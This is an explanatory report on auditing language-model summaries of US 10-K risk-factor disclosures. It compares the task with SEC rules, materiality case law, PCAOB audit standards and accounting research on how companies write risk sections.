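# Can a language model's reading of company risk disclosures be audited? The comparison with SEC mandatory disclosure

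## Risk disclosures, model readings and what an audit would check

Public companies in the United States describe the risks they face in an annual report called the Form 10-K. Investors and researchers now often give that description to a language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that generates text in response to text, and work from its output. The report is long, the company writes it, and no accountant audits the section on risk.

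### The 10-K and its risk section

Most US public companies must file a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules fix the order of topics. Item 1 describes the business. Item 1A, "Risk Factors", covers the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Item 7, Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), is management's commentary on the year's results, and it may return to the same risks and describe what the company is doing about them. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains that the agency sets the required topics and its staff review filings, but it does not vouch for their accuracy. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report.

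Item 1A became compulsory for fiscal years ending on or after 1 December 2005, and smaller companies remain exempt, so a 10-K can lawfully have almost nothing under Item 1A. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) used a sample of 15,600 filings from 2000 to 2025. The archive held no Item 1A for 3,202 of them, and 1,271 more had only a placeholder, usually a notice of exemption. A model's empty reading of such a filing may be correct.

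Where the section does exist, it tends to be long. Paul Atkins recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, the text of a February 2026 speech, that the commissioners of 2005 expected two or three pages on what keeps management up at night. He calls the result disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers". Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, reviewed 427 companies in the S&P 500 index and found an average of 14.3 pages containing 32 risk factors, each a captioned passage on one risk. The SEC had amended its rule in 2020 partly to reduce the volume, but the average before the amendment was lower, at 12.2 pages, according to Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*.

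### Why investors hand it to a model

Few people read 14 pages of legal prose for each of several hundred companies, and fewer compare it line by line with last year's version, but language models do both quickly. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents firms that audit public companies, reports in *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026) that 68% of the US institutional investors surveyed said they make extensive or moderate use of AI in their research. In the same survey, 58% said they use AI to summarise the MD&A and risk factors, and 47% to detect changes over time, according to the law firm Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*.

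Sandy Peters of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, goes further and argues that such tools make page counts largely irrelevant. On this view, a reworded risk factor is a signal, and a model can find it however much text surrounds it. The argument depends on the model finding it. Of the investors surveyed, 67% worry about hallucinations, meaning fluent output with no basis in the source, and only 33% mostly or completely trust what their tools produce. Another 54% trust the output but verify it, though it is unclear which parts they check or what they check them against.

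Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their filings so that a model will tend to skip or play down unwelcome information. An auditor of model readings therefore cannot assume that a filing was written without regard to how a model would read it.

### The forms a reading takes

A *reading* is any output in which a language model reports what a filing contains. The most familiar form is the free summary, a few paragraphs or bullet points for which the model chooses the content, order and wording. A free summary doesn't mark how much each risk matters, so readers infer it from the arrangement.

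Structured extraction puts the output into a fixed form. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example. A model receives the whole of Item 1A, typically 4,000 to 20,000 words, and returns a list of risks, each with a short tag and a supporting quotation. Software then converts each quotation into an embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest of 140 risk categories. A separate instance of a model grades each match from 1 to 5. The pipeline discards matches graded below 4, and if several risks land in one category, it keeps only the best match. The output is easy to compare across companies, but a cyber risk that fills three pages and one that fills a sentence each become a single entry.

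A label is narrower still. Gun's models label the economic shocks that have hit a company, using 42 named events (including COVID-19 and Brexit) and a residual category for other shocks. For statistical work, the output becomes 1 if the filing mentions a shock and 0 if it does not. Researchers were labelling filings well before they used language models to do it, and some still do it by hand. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found passages about AI with a keyword search, then sorted 444 sentences into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks themselves.

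Dolphin and colleagues grade how well a quotation fits a category, so a trivial risk that fits its category neatly gets a 5. An investor who wants to know how badly a risk could hurt the company needs a different score, even though the two might look alike.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Checking whether a filing is true requires evidence from outside it, such as internal records or later events. If a company warns that a cyberattack could harm its business when one already has, the company is at fault, and a model that repeats the warning word for word has added no error.

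A reading has *faithfulness* if it agrees with the filing it reports on, whether or not the filing is true. Faithfulness is easiest to test in the reading's *extraction*, meaning which risks it takes from the text. Extraction can fail by *omission*, when the reading leaves out a risk that the filing contains, or by *injection*, when the reading includes something the filing does not. A garbled figure counts as injection because it does not appear in the filing.

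An audit would check *weighting*, which is whether the reading gives each risk fitting importance. A reading weights risks through inclusion, order, length, wording or an explicit score. A summary can leave a badly wrong impression even when every sentence is faithful, because it puts a grave risk in the last line or spends half the page on a routine one.

Extraction and weighting overlap when a risk is omitted. If a pipeline is supposed to list every risk, any omission is an error. A summary has to leave some risks out, so whether an omission is a fault depends on how much the missing risk mattered.

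The filing is only a weak guide to which risks matter most. The SEC's guide tells investors that companies generally list risk factors in order of importance. But companies also group them under headings, about five on average, and Kingsley and Jaconi found 75 companies with 20 or more risk factors under a single heading. Atkins questions whether the section exists mainly to inform investors or to build a defence against lawsuits. If it is mainly a legal defence, a risk's position and length need not reflect what worries management.

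### An invented filing and two summaries

In a made-up example that illustrates these distinctions, a filing contains ten risks. Two are severe: one customer provides 60% of revenue, and the company is close to breaching a loan covenant, a loan condition that can let the lender demand early repayment if it is broken. The other eight are general risks, all on topics that Kingsley and Jaconi found companies commonly put under a "general risk factors" heading. Summaries A and B each list six risks, five from the filing and one that is not in it.

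| Risk | In the filing? | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer provides 60% of revenue | Yes, severe | – | Listed |
| Loan covenant close to breach | Yes, severe | – | Listed |
| Economic downturn | Yes, general | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of key staff | Yes, general | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Yes, general | Listed | Listed |
| Litigation | Yes, general | Listed | – |
| Natural disaster | Yes, general | Listed | – |
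| Change in tax law | Yes, general | – | – |
| Share price volatility | Yes, general | – | – |
| Damage to reputation | Yes, general | – | – |
| Losses on foreign currency | No | Listed | Listed |

Both summaries contain an injection and omit risks, but a potential lender to this company would fare very differently with each. A lender who sees only Summary A might approve a loan they would have refused after reading the full filing. This is a *decision flip*, where a reader of the summary reaches a different judgment from a reader of the full text.

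### What an audit needs

An *audit* is an independent check of a reading against criteria fixed in advance, with recorded evidence and a stated conclusion. Financial auditors have worked out much of what this requires. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, covers evidence in *AS 1105*. The standard governs financial audits, not model readings, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

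An auditor would first identify the filing and the sections of it, the model and prompt, and the output to be checked. The output has to be a stored one, because running the prompt again may produce a different reading from the one an investor relied on. Gun found that responses varied across retries in all four model set-ups tested.

The audit criteria must specify in advance what counts as one risk, how closely a quotation must match its source, and which omissions count as errors. Otherwise, whoever produced the reading can defend almost any omission as a reasonable editorial choice.

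The PCAOB requires auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence, and adds that more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. This matters for *grounding*, the practice of tying each statement in a reading to the passage that supports it. Gun requires a verbatim quotation for every record and checks the quotations automatically, but describes those checks as testing "form and provenance only". The checks show that the words come from the filing, but not that they support the label, and matching more quotations would not change that. Asking the model whether it missed anything provides even weaker evidence. It resembles what auditors call inquiry, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry of a company's staff as sufficient by itself.

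Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from the party under audit, so a model's reading needs a check that is independent of both the model and the firm that sells its output. A second model may not be independent enough, because if both models misread a clause in the same way, their agreement hides the mistake. This is called a *shared error*. The usual remedy is a *validation sample*, a set of filings that trusted readers have read carefully, so that an auditor can compare the model's readings with theirs.

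An auditor who checks only the readings that look suspicious may learn a lot about them, but under the PCAOB standard the auditor cannot project those results to the rest.

### The auditor's assertions, applied to a reading

Financial auditors break the broad claim that a set of accounts is fair into smaller claims, called assertions, and test each one. AS 1105 lists five but allows others if they are good enough to identify the kinds of misstatement that might occur, so adapting the assertions to model readings is consistent with the standard.

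| Assertion | In financial statements | In a reading of a filing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Assets exist and recorded transactions took place | Each risk in the reading appears in the filing (tests for injection) |
| Completeness | The statements include everything they should | Risks in the filing reach the reading (tests for omission) |
| Valuation or allocation | Items appear at appropriate amounts | Each risk gets fitting importance (tests weighting) |
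| Presentation and disclosure | Classification and description are proper | Labels and wording fit the passage |
| Rights and obligations | The assets and debts are the company's own | The reading attaches the risk to the right party, for instance not a supplier's debt to the company |

Accuracy is not one of the five, but elsewhere in the standard the PCAOB tells auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces. A model's reading is accurate if its details match the disclosure. For example, if the disclosure states that a large customer provides 60% of revenue, the reading must give that figure and not 16%.

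To test existence, an auditor starts from the model's reading and traces each risk back to the filing. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the filing and looks for each of its risks in the reading. The completeness test is slower because someone has to read the filing, so it is easy to skip. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 of their keyword matches by hand and found that only two did not concern AI. They acknowledge that this check gives no estimate of recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds.

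Valuation is harder to test than existence or completeness. An existence test finds the same fault, the foreign currency risk, in Summaries A and B, and a completeness test that treats all risks alike finds the same number of gaps in each. To tell the summaries apart, an auditor needs a criterion that ranks the dominant customer and the covenant above a change in tax law. Accountants have detailed rules for valuing a debt, but nobody has written equivalent rules for how much space a summary should give a risk. The ranking is obvious by design in the invented filing, but two careful analysts could easily disagree about the ranking in a real filing with 32 risk factors. The closest official standard is the legal idea of a *material* risk, one that is important to a reasonable investor's decision, but securities law applies that idea to the companies that write the filings.

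## How the SEC regime makes firms describe their risks, and who checks

US securities law requires companies to disclose their material risks but leaves them nearly free to decide how prominently each one appears. Company officers, auditors, SEC staff and investors' lawyers all check the disclosures in some way, but none of them is responsible for checking that each risk gets the right emphasis.

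### From the prospectus to the annual report

Risk factors began in the prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it offers them securities. The SEC first published guidance on them in 1964, and for decades it called for the "principal" or "most significant" risks. In 2005 the commissioners extended the requirement to annual reports by creating Item 1A. Atkins, then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported the change. According to a guide from Lexis Practice Advisor, a company need not repeat its risk factors in quarterly reports, but it must report any material change in them.

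Companies write a prospectus for a single offering but file a 10-K every year. Lawyers have little reason to delete an old warning if a shareholder might later sue over its absence, so the risk section tends to grow. When the SEC revised its rule in 2020, it cited research finding that the word count of risk sections grew by more than 50% from 2006 to 2014, compared with about 10% for the rest of the 10-K. In 1997 the agency had asked the public about limiting the number of risk factors or pages, but it dropped the idea a year later.

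### What Item 105 requires

Regulation S-K is the SEC's set of rules for what companies disclose outside their financial statements, and its Item 105 governs the risk section. The current wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), dates from the 2020 amendments. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. It must group them under headings, give each one a subcaption, and explain concisely how each affects the company or its securities. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that does include them must put them at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also summarize the principal risks near the front of the report, in no more than two pages of bulleted or numbered statements.

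Before 2020 the rule called for the "most significant" risk factors, and the SEC expected the change to "material" ones to reduce generic warnings. Some commenters doubted that it would shorten filings much, and they were right. The change also affects readers who want to know which risks matter most, because "most significant" implies a comparison between risks, while the materiality of each risk can be judged separately.

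Item 105 does not name topics that companies must cover, so there is no official list for checking whether a risk section is complete. One commenter wanted the SEC to make cybersecurity a required topic, but the SEC declined because it preferred a principles-based rule. It also declined to require companies to explain what management does about generic risks.

The two-page summary is the closest a company comes to officially stating its main risks. SEC staff estimated that about 40% of filers had risk sections long enough to need one. According to the rule release, Nareit, a trade group for real estate companies, worried that choosing "principal" risks would amount to ranking them. The SEC replied that other rules already required similar summaries, and it accepted that companies might include some risks and omit others. An auditor of a model's reading could compare the risks the model selects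 with those in the company's summary. The comparison would be rough because the summary only separates included risks from omitted ones and need not rank the risks in either group.

### No duty to rank

The SEC asked whether companies should have to discuss their more significant risks first, and several commenters were in favour. The Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, objected that many risks are uncertain, hard to quantify and often equally serious, so ranking them would cost money and expose companies to lawsuits over the order they chose.

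The final rule does not require companies to rank their risks. The SEC acknowledged that an order of priority could be useful in some circumstances, but it wanted companies to have flexibility, and it noted that they are free to write their risk factors so that their relative importance is apparent. The SEC's guide for investors therefore describes a common practice when it says that companies generally list risks in order of importance. The 2020 amendments may have weakened that practice by requiring headings. General Motors opposed the requirement because grouping risks by topic would prevent companies from listing them by materiality. A company can still put its most serious risk first under each heading, but readers cannot assume from the rule that it has.

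### The European rule

The European Union's Prospectus Regulation covers documents for public offers and stock market listings, so it is closer to the US rules on prospectuses than to those on the 10-K. Its Article 16 used to require companies to mention the most material risks in each category first. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2809* (2024) changed that rule in the first week of December 2024, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2024). Companies must now list the most material risks in each category in a way consistent with their own assessment of materiality, as Mondaq's *EU Prospectus Regulation* (2024) explains.

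Under the EU rules, a company must still assess each risk by its probability and the expected size of the harm, and it may publish the result on a scale of low, medium or high. Lawyers describe the amendment as the end of the ranking requirement, but a list that put a trivial risk ahead of a grave one would be hard to reconcile with an assessment that rated the grave one higher. The order may therefore still carry some information, but less than it did. The EU has become stricter than the SEC on generic risks. The 2024 amendments prohibit risk factors that are generic or serve only as disclaimers, according to Ashurst's *EU Prospectus Regulation* (2024), while Item 105 only discourages generic ones.

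European authorities also check earlier. The consolidated regulation published by the European Union (2026) bars a company from publishing a prospectus until a national authority has approved it. The authority normally has 10 working days to decide, or 20 for a company new to the public markets, and must specify any changes it wants. A missed deadline does not count as approval, and the published text must be identical to the approved one. The authority examines whether the document is complete, comprehensible and consistent, but a prospectus could meet all three standards and still misstate how serious a risk is.

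### Which risks are material

US courts also weigh probability against harm, but they developed this approach through lawsuits. The basic definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Later decisions apply the same test to investment decisions. The Court avoided a low threshold because managers afraid of liability might otherwise bury shareholders in trivia. Atkins cited that warning in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* when he opened a review of the SEC's disclosure rules in January 2026.

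A reasonable investor can judge the importance of a past event more easily than that of an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its magnitude for the company. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure, but the Court rejected any such bright line.

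Suppose the invented company in the previous section would lose $300 million if its main customer left and $5 million if tax law changed.

| Risk | Loss if it happens | Chance within a year | Loss × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main customer leaves (first analyst) | $300 million | 10% | $30 million |
| Main customer leaves (second analyst) | $300 million | 1% | $3 million |
| Tax law changes | $5 million | 60% | $3 million |

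The first analyst would rank the customer risk far above the tax change, even though the tax change is six times as likely. The second, who is more optimistic about the customer, gets the same product for both risks. Many investors would still want to hear about the customer first, because losing $300 million could destroy the company and losing $5 million could not. *Basic* requires balancing probability and magnitude, and multiplying them is only one way to do that. Risk factors also rarely state probabilities, so the legal test often doesn't determine the order of the risks.

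### Officers, auditors and SEC staff

The chief executive and chief financial officer are the first to vouch for a 10-K. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, each certifies that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They also take responsibility for disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information from around the company to the people who write its reports. An officer who signs a second required certification knowing that the report does not meet its requirements is subject to criminal penalties.

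Of all the people who check a risk section, these officers know the most about the company and have the strongest interest in how it looks. They certify the report as a whole, and only to the best of their knowledge. Neither certification includes a statement that the risk factors appear in a sensible order or at a sensible length.

The outside auditor checks the risk section far less thoroughly than the accounts. AS 2710, the PCAOB standard on text that accompanies audited financial statements, requires the auditor to read that text and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the statements. For example, accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue. If the notes to the accounts showed one customer providing 60% of revenue and the risk section stated that the company did not depend on any single customer, the auditor should notice.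 The auditor would ask the company to correct the text and, if it refused, could add a paragraph about the inconsistency to the audit report, withhold the report or resign.

Beyond checking for such inconsistencies, the auditor is not required by AS 2710 to corroborate other information in the document. An auditor who notices a material misstatement of fact should raise it with the company, but does not have to look for one. If the risk section accurately mentions the dominant customer in its last paragraph, after ten pages on the weather and the economy, nothing in it contradicts the accounts.

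SEC staff review reports after companies file them. Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to review every listed company at least once every three years, though a review may cover only part of a filing. If they have doubts, they send the company a comment letter. The company must explain its disclosure, amend the report or promise to improve future filings, and the SEC publishes the correspondence once the review is over. These letters are useful evidence because they show what puzzled a trained reader, often with the company's answer.

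SEC staff work mainly from the filing, other public information and what the company tells them, so they can spot a vague or contradictory risk factor more easily than a well-written false one. A company can also file two annual reports between reviews. So the absence of a comment letter is weak evidence that a risk section is sound.

### What investors can sue over

Investors who sue a company under antifraud law can demand its internal documents if a judge lets the case proceed. To win damages under the main antifraud provision, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, they must show, among other things, that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement and that the statement caused them a loss.

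*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) limits such suits. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and an international shipping rule due in 2020 would restrict the use of high-sulphur fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make anything the company said misleading, cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. This applies even if an SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. Investors can still sue over half-truths, which the Court illustrated with a child who ate a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert.

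The rule Macquarie had allegedly broken concerned the MD&A, but the reasoning seems to apply to Item 105 too. Companies are still not free to stay silent, because the SEC can enforce its disclosure rules, and investors who buy securities in a registered offering can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement omits a required material fact.

A risk factor may mislead investors if it warns that something could happen when it already has. Investors who sued Alphabet alleged that in March 2018 its subsidiary Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data from the Google+ social network for about three years. Alphabet's annual report had warned that such problems could harm its business, and its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed claims over those statements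 to proceed on that reasoning. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

Facebook's case went a step further. Its 2016 annual report warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although the company already knew that data had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' claims go ahead in 2023, even though the misuse had not yet visibly hurt Facebook's business when it filed the report. Goudreault, Jensen and Ormsbee (2026), in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, add that the company paid $100 million to settle with the SEC. (They also mention a $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission, but that case was about privacy.)

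The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without a decision. The law therefore still varies between courts. The Sixth Circuit, for example, has treated risk factors as statements about the future, in which companies need not report what has already gone wrong.

In both cases the evidence came from inside the companies and reached the public through the press. The cases also show that a faithful reading has to preserve wording that says a risk has already materialized. If a filing states that hackers have broken into the company's systems and could do so again, a model that shortens this to "cyberattacks could harm the business" turns an honest disclosure into the kind of statement Facebook was sued over.

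Lawsuits over emphasis are also possible in principle. Under the "buried facts" doctrine, some courts have found disclosure inadequate where a company scattered or hid important information so that a reasonable shareholder would miss its significance. Because the doctrine deals with concealment, it offers little help in deciding whether a company gave an openly disclosed risk too little space.

The threat of liability makes risk disclosures longer. A 1995 statute protects companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts if "meaningful cautionary" language accompanies the forecasts, and risk factors supply that language. Private fraud claims increasingly target the risk factors themselves, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), and companies have responded by adding more of them and repeating unchanged ones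 every quarter. An unnecessary warning adds almost no legal risk, but a company that omits a necessary one may lose a defence in court. The next section covers studies of whether the extra text still informs investors.

### Atkins's two proposals

In his February 2026 speech, Atkins acknowledged that the 2020 amendments may have persuaded some companies to cut their risk sections to under 15 pages, but said that many more kept their long sections and added a summary. He did not blame the SEC's own rule for the length. He proposed one remedy for each purpose that risk factors might serve.

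If risk factors exist to inform investors, the SEC or each company could publish a separate set of general risks, such as natural disasters and geopolitical conflict, that would work like the general terms and conditions of investing in any security. A company would refer to this set and use its annual report for its own risks. If risk factors exist mainly as a legal defence, Atkins would consider a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability under stated conditions. Under this rule, a company's failure to disclose the effects of a publicised event would not count as a material omission if the event was reasonably likely to affect most companies.

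Goudreault and colleagues, whose firm represents investors, doubt that a separate set of risks would shorten disclosures, because companies would still want an exhaustive list of their own to use in court. Their deeper objection is that the safe harbor would judge materiality from the company's perspective, while the law uses a reasonable investor's. They ask whether Facebook could have escaped liability under the safe harbor.

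That seems unlikely under Atkins's wording. His safe harbor covers omissions of events that affect most companies, but the misuse of Facebook's data was particular to Facebook, and the complaint was about a misleading statement. The worry would be stronger if the SEC drafted the protection around broad types of risk, such as "data misuse", and let companies treat their own incidents as examples.

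Lawyers who advise companies see other gaps. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) points out that courts could disagree about which events are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure Reform*, notes that companies also face disclosure claims outside the securities laws, and the SEC cannot shield them from those. If so, a cautious lawyer might leave the generic warnings in.

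The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation supports safe harbors and wants the SEC to confirm that materiality concerns a company's economic value. Peters has argued that AI makes long filings less of a problem. The Committee replies that a tool that finds the relevant passage does not make the irrelevant ones more valuable, and that companies still have to pay for writing them. The reply is fair about costs, but it does not show whether long filings still leave readers with such tools worse off.

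A separate set of general risks would also split a company's disclosure across two documents. A model given only the 10-K could miss risks the company had adopted by reference, and an auditor would have to decide whether to count that as an omission.

### Where the rules stand

None of this has become law. When Atkins opened the wider review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, he asked for comments by 13 April. The SEC had originally planned to issue a proposal in April, according to Thomson Reuters' *Disclosure Rationalization Project Likely Means Major Overhaul of SEC Rules*. By August the target was October, which Lynn (2026) called very ambitious in *Back to School Edition*. In early December there was still no sign of a published proposal.

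On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed changes to its executive pay rules. Among other changes, companies would have to detail the pay of two executives, down from typically five or more. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 105 among the rules to be amended. The pay changes are only a proposal, and existing requirements remain in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

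Another SEC proposal, made in May 2026 to extend relief for smaller companies, could affect risk sections more. If the final rules extended the existing exemption from Item 1A to more companies, more 10-Ks could leave out risk factors. Faegre Drinker (2026) expects companies to reassess their status under the new categories once final rules take effect.

Lynn expected that the wider overhaul, even if proposed in the autumn, would not change companies' obligations before the middle of 2027. Companies now drafting their 10-Ks for 2026 must therefore follow the 2020 version of Item 105.

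## What studies of filings show about firms' own risk reporting

Companies have some freedom over how much to write about each risk, and only their filings can show how they use it. Accounting researchers have compared the text of thousands of 10-Ks with the companies' finances and share prices. Their results matter for model readings because a model can extract from a filing only what the company put in it. If companies consistently wrote more about their more serious risks, a model could weight each risk by the length of its discussion.

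### Length and exposure

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, extracted the risk section (Item 1A) from 10-Ks for 2005 to 2008 and counted occurrences of more than 300 risk-related key words. Their sample has 9,076 firm-years, each one company's filing for one year. The average risk section ran to 4,902 words. Companies with more debt, lower profits and more volatile share prices wrote longer ones.

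The researchers also sorted the key words by type of risk. Companies with more debt devoted a larger share of their key words to financial risk, a pattern that pure boilerplate would not show. The average share was 13%. On these estimates, a company with debt equal to half its assets would devote about seven percentage points more to financial risk than a similar company with no debt.

That result compares companies with each other, but an investor with a single filing has to compare the risks within it. In the average risk section, 36% of the key words were about economy-wide risks and only 2% were about tax. That 18-to-1 ratio doesn't necessarily measure how dangerous the two kinds of risk were to the average company.

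The link between the number of risk key words in a filing and later share price movements is weaker. A company at the 25th percentile used 151 key words, and one at the 75th percentile used 396, more than two and a half times as many. Campbell and colleagues estimate that moving from the lower figure to the higher one is associated with only a 2.5% higher beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, and 1.9% more volatility over the following year. These estimates allow for risk that investors could already see in the accounts and past share prices. The sample excludes shares priced below $2, which leaves out some of the most troubled companies.

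### Why risk sections are long

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied whole 10-Ks from 75,991 firm-years between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. To find out what companies had added, they used a statistical technique to group words that tend to appear together, then labelled the 150 resulting topics. Three topics account for virtually all the growth: the valuation and write-down of assets, internal controls, and risk factors. The risk topic added about 2,100 words to the median report.

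Much of the text in these reports reuses wording from earlier reports or wording common to many companies. In the median report, 67% of the words were in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the previous year's report, and 29% were in sentences containing boilerplate, which Dyer and colleagues define as four-word phrases that are extremely common across companies. Companies for which the new requirements were probably less relevant still added text, often particularly generic text, so the length of their disclosures reflects the existence of the requirements more than the size of their risks.

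Legal caution probably explains some of the length too, but this study provides little direct evidence for it, because the growth remained after the researchers controlled for litigation risk. That control mainly picks up differences between companies, so it would miss the effect if lawyers advised every company to keep its old warnings. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding in so broad a study. Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure how useful the text was.

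The number of risk factors reported by the largest companies has grown only slowly in recent years. Kingsley and colleagues counted an average of 31.5 in the 2024 reports of 434 S&P 500 companies, up from just under 31 before the 2020 amendments. Kingsley and Jaconi's 2026 count was 32. Only 24% of companies included a summary of their principal risks in the 2024 reports, so for about three-quarters of large companies, an auditor has no company summary to compare with a model's choice of risks.

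### Specific detail

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured the precision of risk sections, which a word count misses, across 14,865 firm-years from 2006 to 2011. Software counted the names of people, places and organizations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times, then divided the total by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as its supplier scores higher than one that mentions "one supplier". The average was about five such details per 100 words, lower than in the rest of the 10-K. Accounting students' ratings of a sample of risk sections agreed moderately with the software's scores (the correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

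Share prices move more when risk sections are specific. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity goes with an extra 0.08 percentage points of price movement, in either direction, over the three days around the filing. This is small compared with the average movement of 4%. Amounts of money and dates contributed most to the effect. To check whether the result only reflected companies whose shares always react strongly, Hope and colleagues matched risk sections filed in 2006 to the same companies' filings from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed, and found no effect.

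Hope and colleagues also examined 627 firm-years of forecasts by analysts at Morgan Stanley, who give a best-case and a worst-case valuation for each share. A wide gap between the two should mean that the share price could end up far from the analyst's main forecast. They found that the gap reliably indicated this only for companies whose risk sections were specific. The sample is small and comes from a single bank.

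Investors seem to use specific details such as names and figures, so an auditor has good reason to check whether a model's reading keeps them. A model that turns "one customer provides 60% of revenue" into "the company depends on key customers" has dropped such a detail. But specificity is a poor measure of a risk's severity. Companies that spend more on research and development write less specific risk factors, which Hope and colleagues attribute to the cost of revealing information to competitors. A company might therefore describe a grave threat to a secret product only vaguely.

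### Risk sections drafted with AI

AI drafting may now be removing some of this detail from filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, written by one of the researchers, describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US risk sections between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences the researchers classed as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Risk sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less when these filings came out, and prices reacted less and more slowly.

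A rise of only 38% suggests that the researchers' method also classed many sentences from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. Few companies could have drafted a filing with a language model in 2019, so the method may partly be detecting formulaic human prose. If so, some of the measured link between AI and vagueness comes from the method itself. The market results are also only associations, since companies with little new to report may be the most willing to let a model draft their filings.

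If the finding holds up, it limits what a faithfulness check can achieve. Suppose a company's first draft names a supplier that is about to fail, and an AI tool rewrites this as "potential supply chain disruption" before publication. A model that repeats the published phrase has made no error, but the investor still doesn't learn about the supplier.

### Changes from one year to the next

Most of a risk section is predictable. Campbell and colleagues report that the previous year's disclosure and the company's financial characteristics together explain about 80% of the variation in their measure. The unexpected part can be valuable to investors. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared US companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their text least and bet against those that changed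 it most would have earned 34 to 58 basis points a month more than standard risk models predict. For changes to the risk section alone, the excess return was 188 basis points a month, or over 22% a year.

One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company. Baxter warned in its 10-K for 2008 that it might face additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pumps. A year later it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move noticeably when Baxter filed the report in February 2010. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported tighter federal regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks. A model that summarized only the newer filing could easily have dropped the added words, because their importance is clearest when the two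 versions are compared. An auditor checking for such changes would need both years' filings.

Across the whole sample, Cohen and colleagues found no price reaction when companies filed the changed reports. Campbell and colleagues, however, found lower returns around the filing date when a risk section had more risk words than expected, and *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* links updated risk factors to lower returns around the date of the quarterly filing. These studies measure different things, so they don't settle how quickly investors notice new risks. Any delay may have shortened since 2014, now that many institutional investors use AI to detect changes.

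Comparing risk factors one by one also seems to help. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracks changes in individual risk factors and finds that they add information beyond total word counts. Larger changes go with a lower variance risk premium, which the researchers use as a measure of investors' uncertainty about a company's risk.

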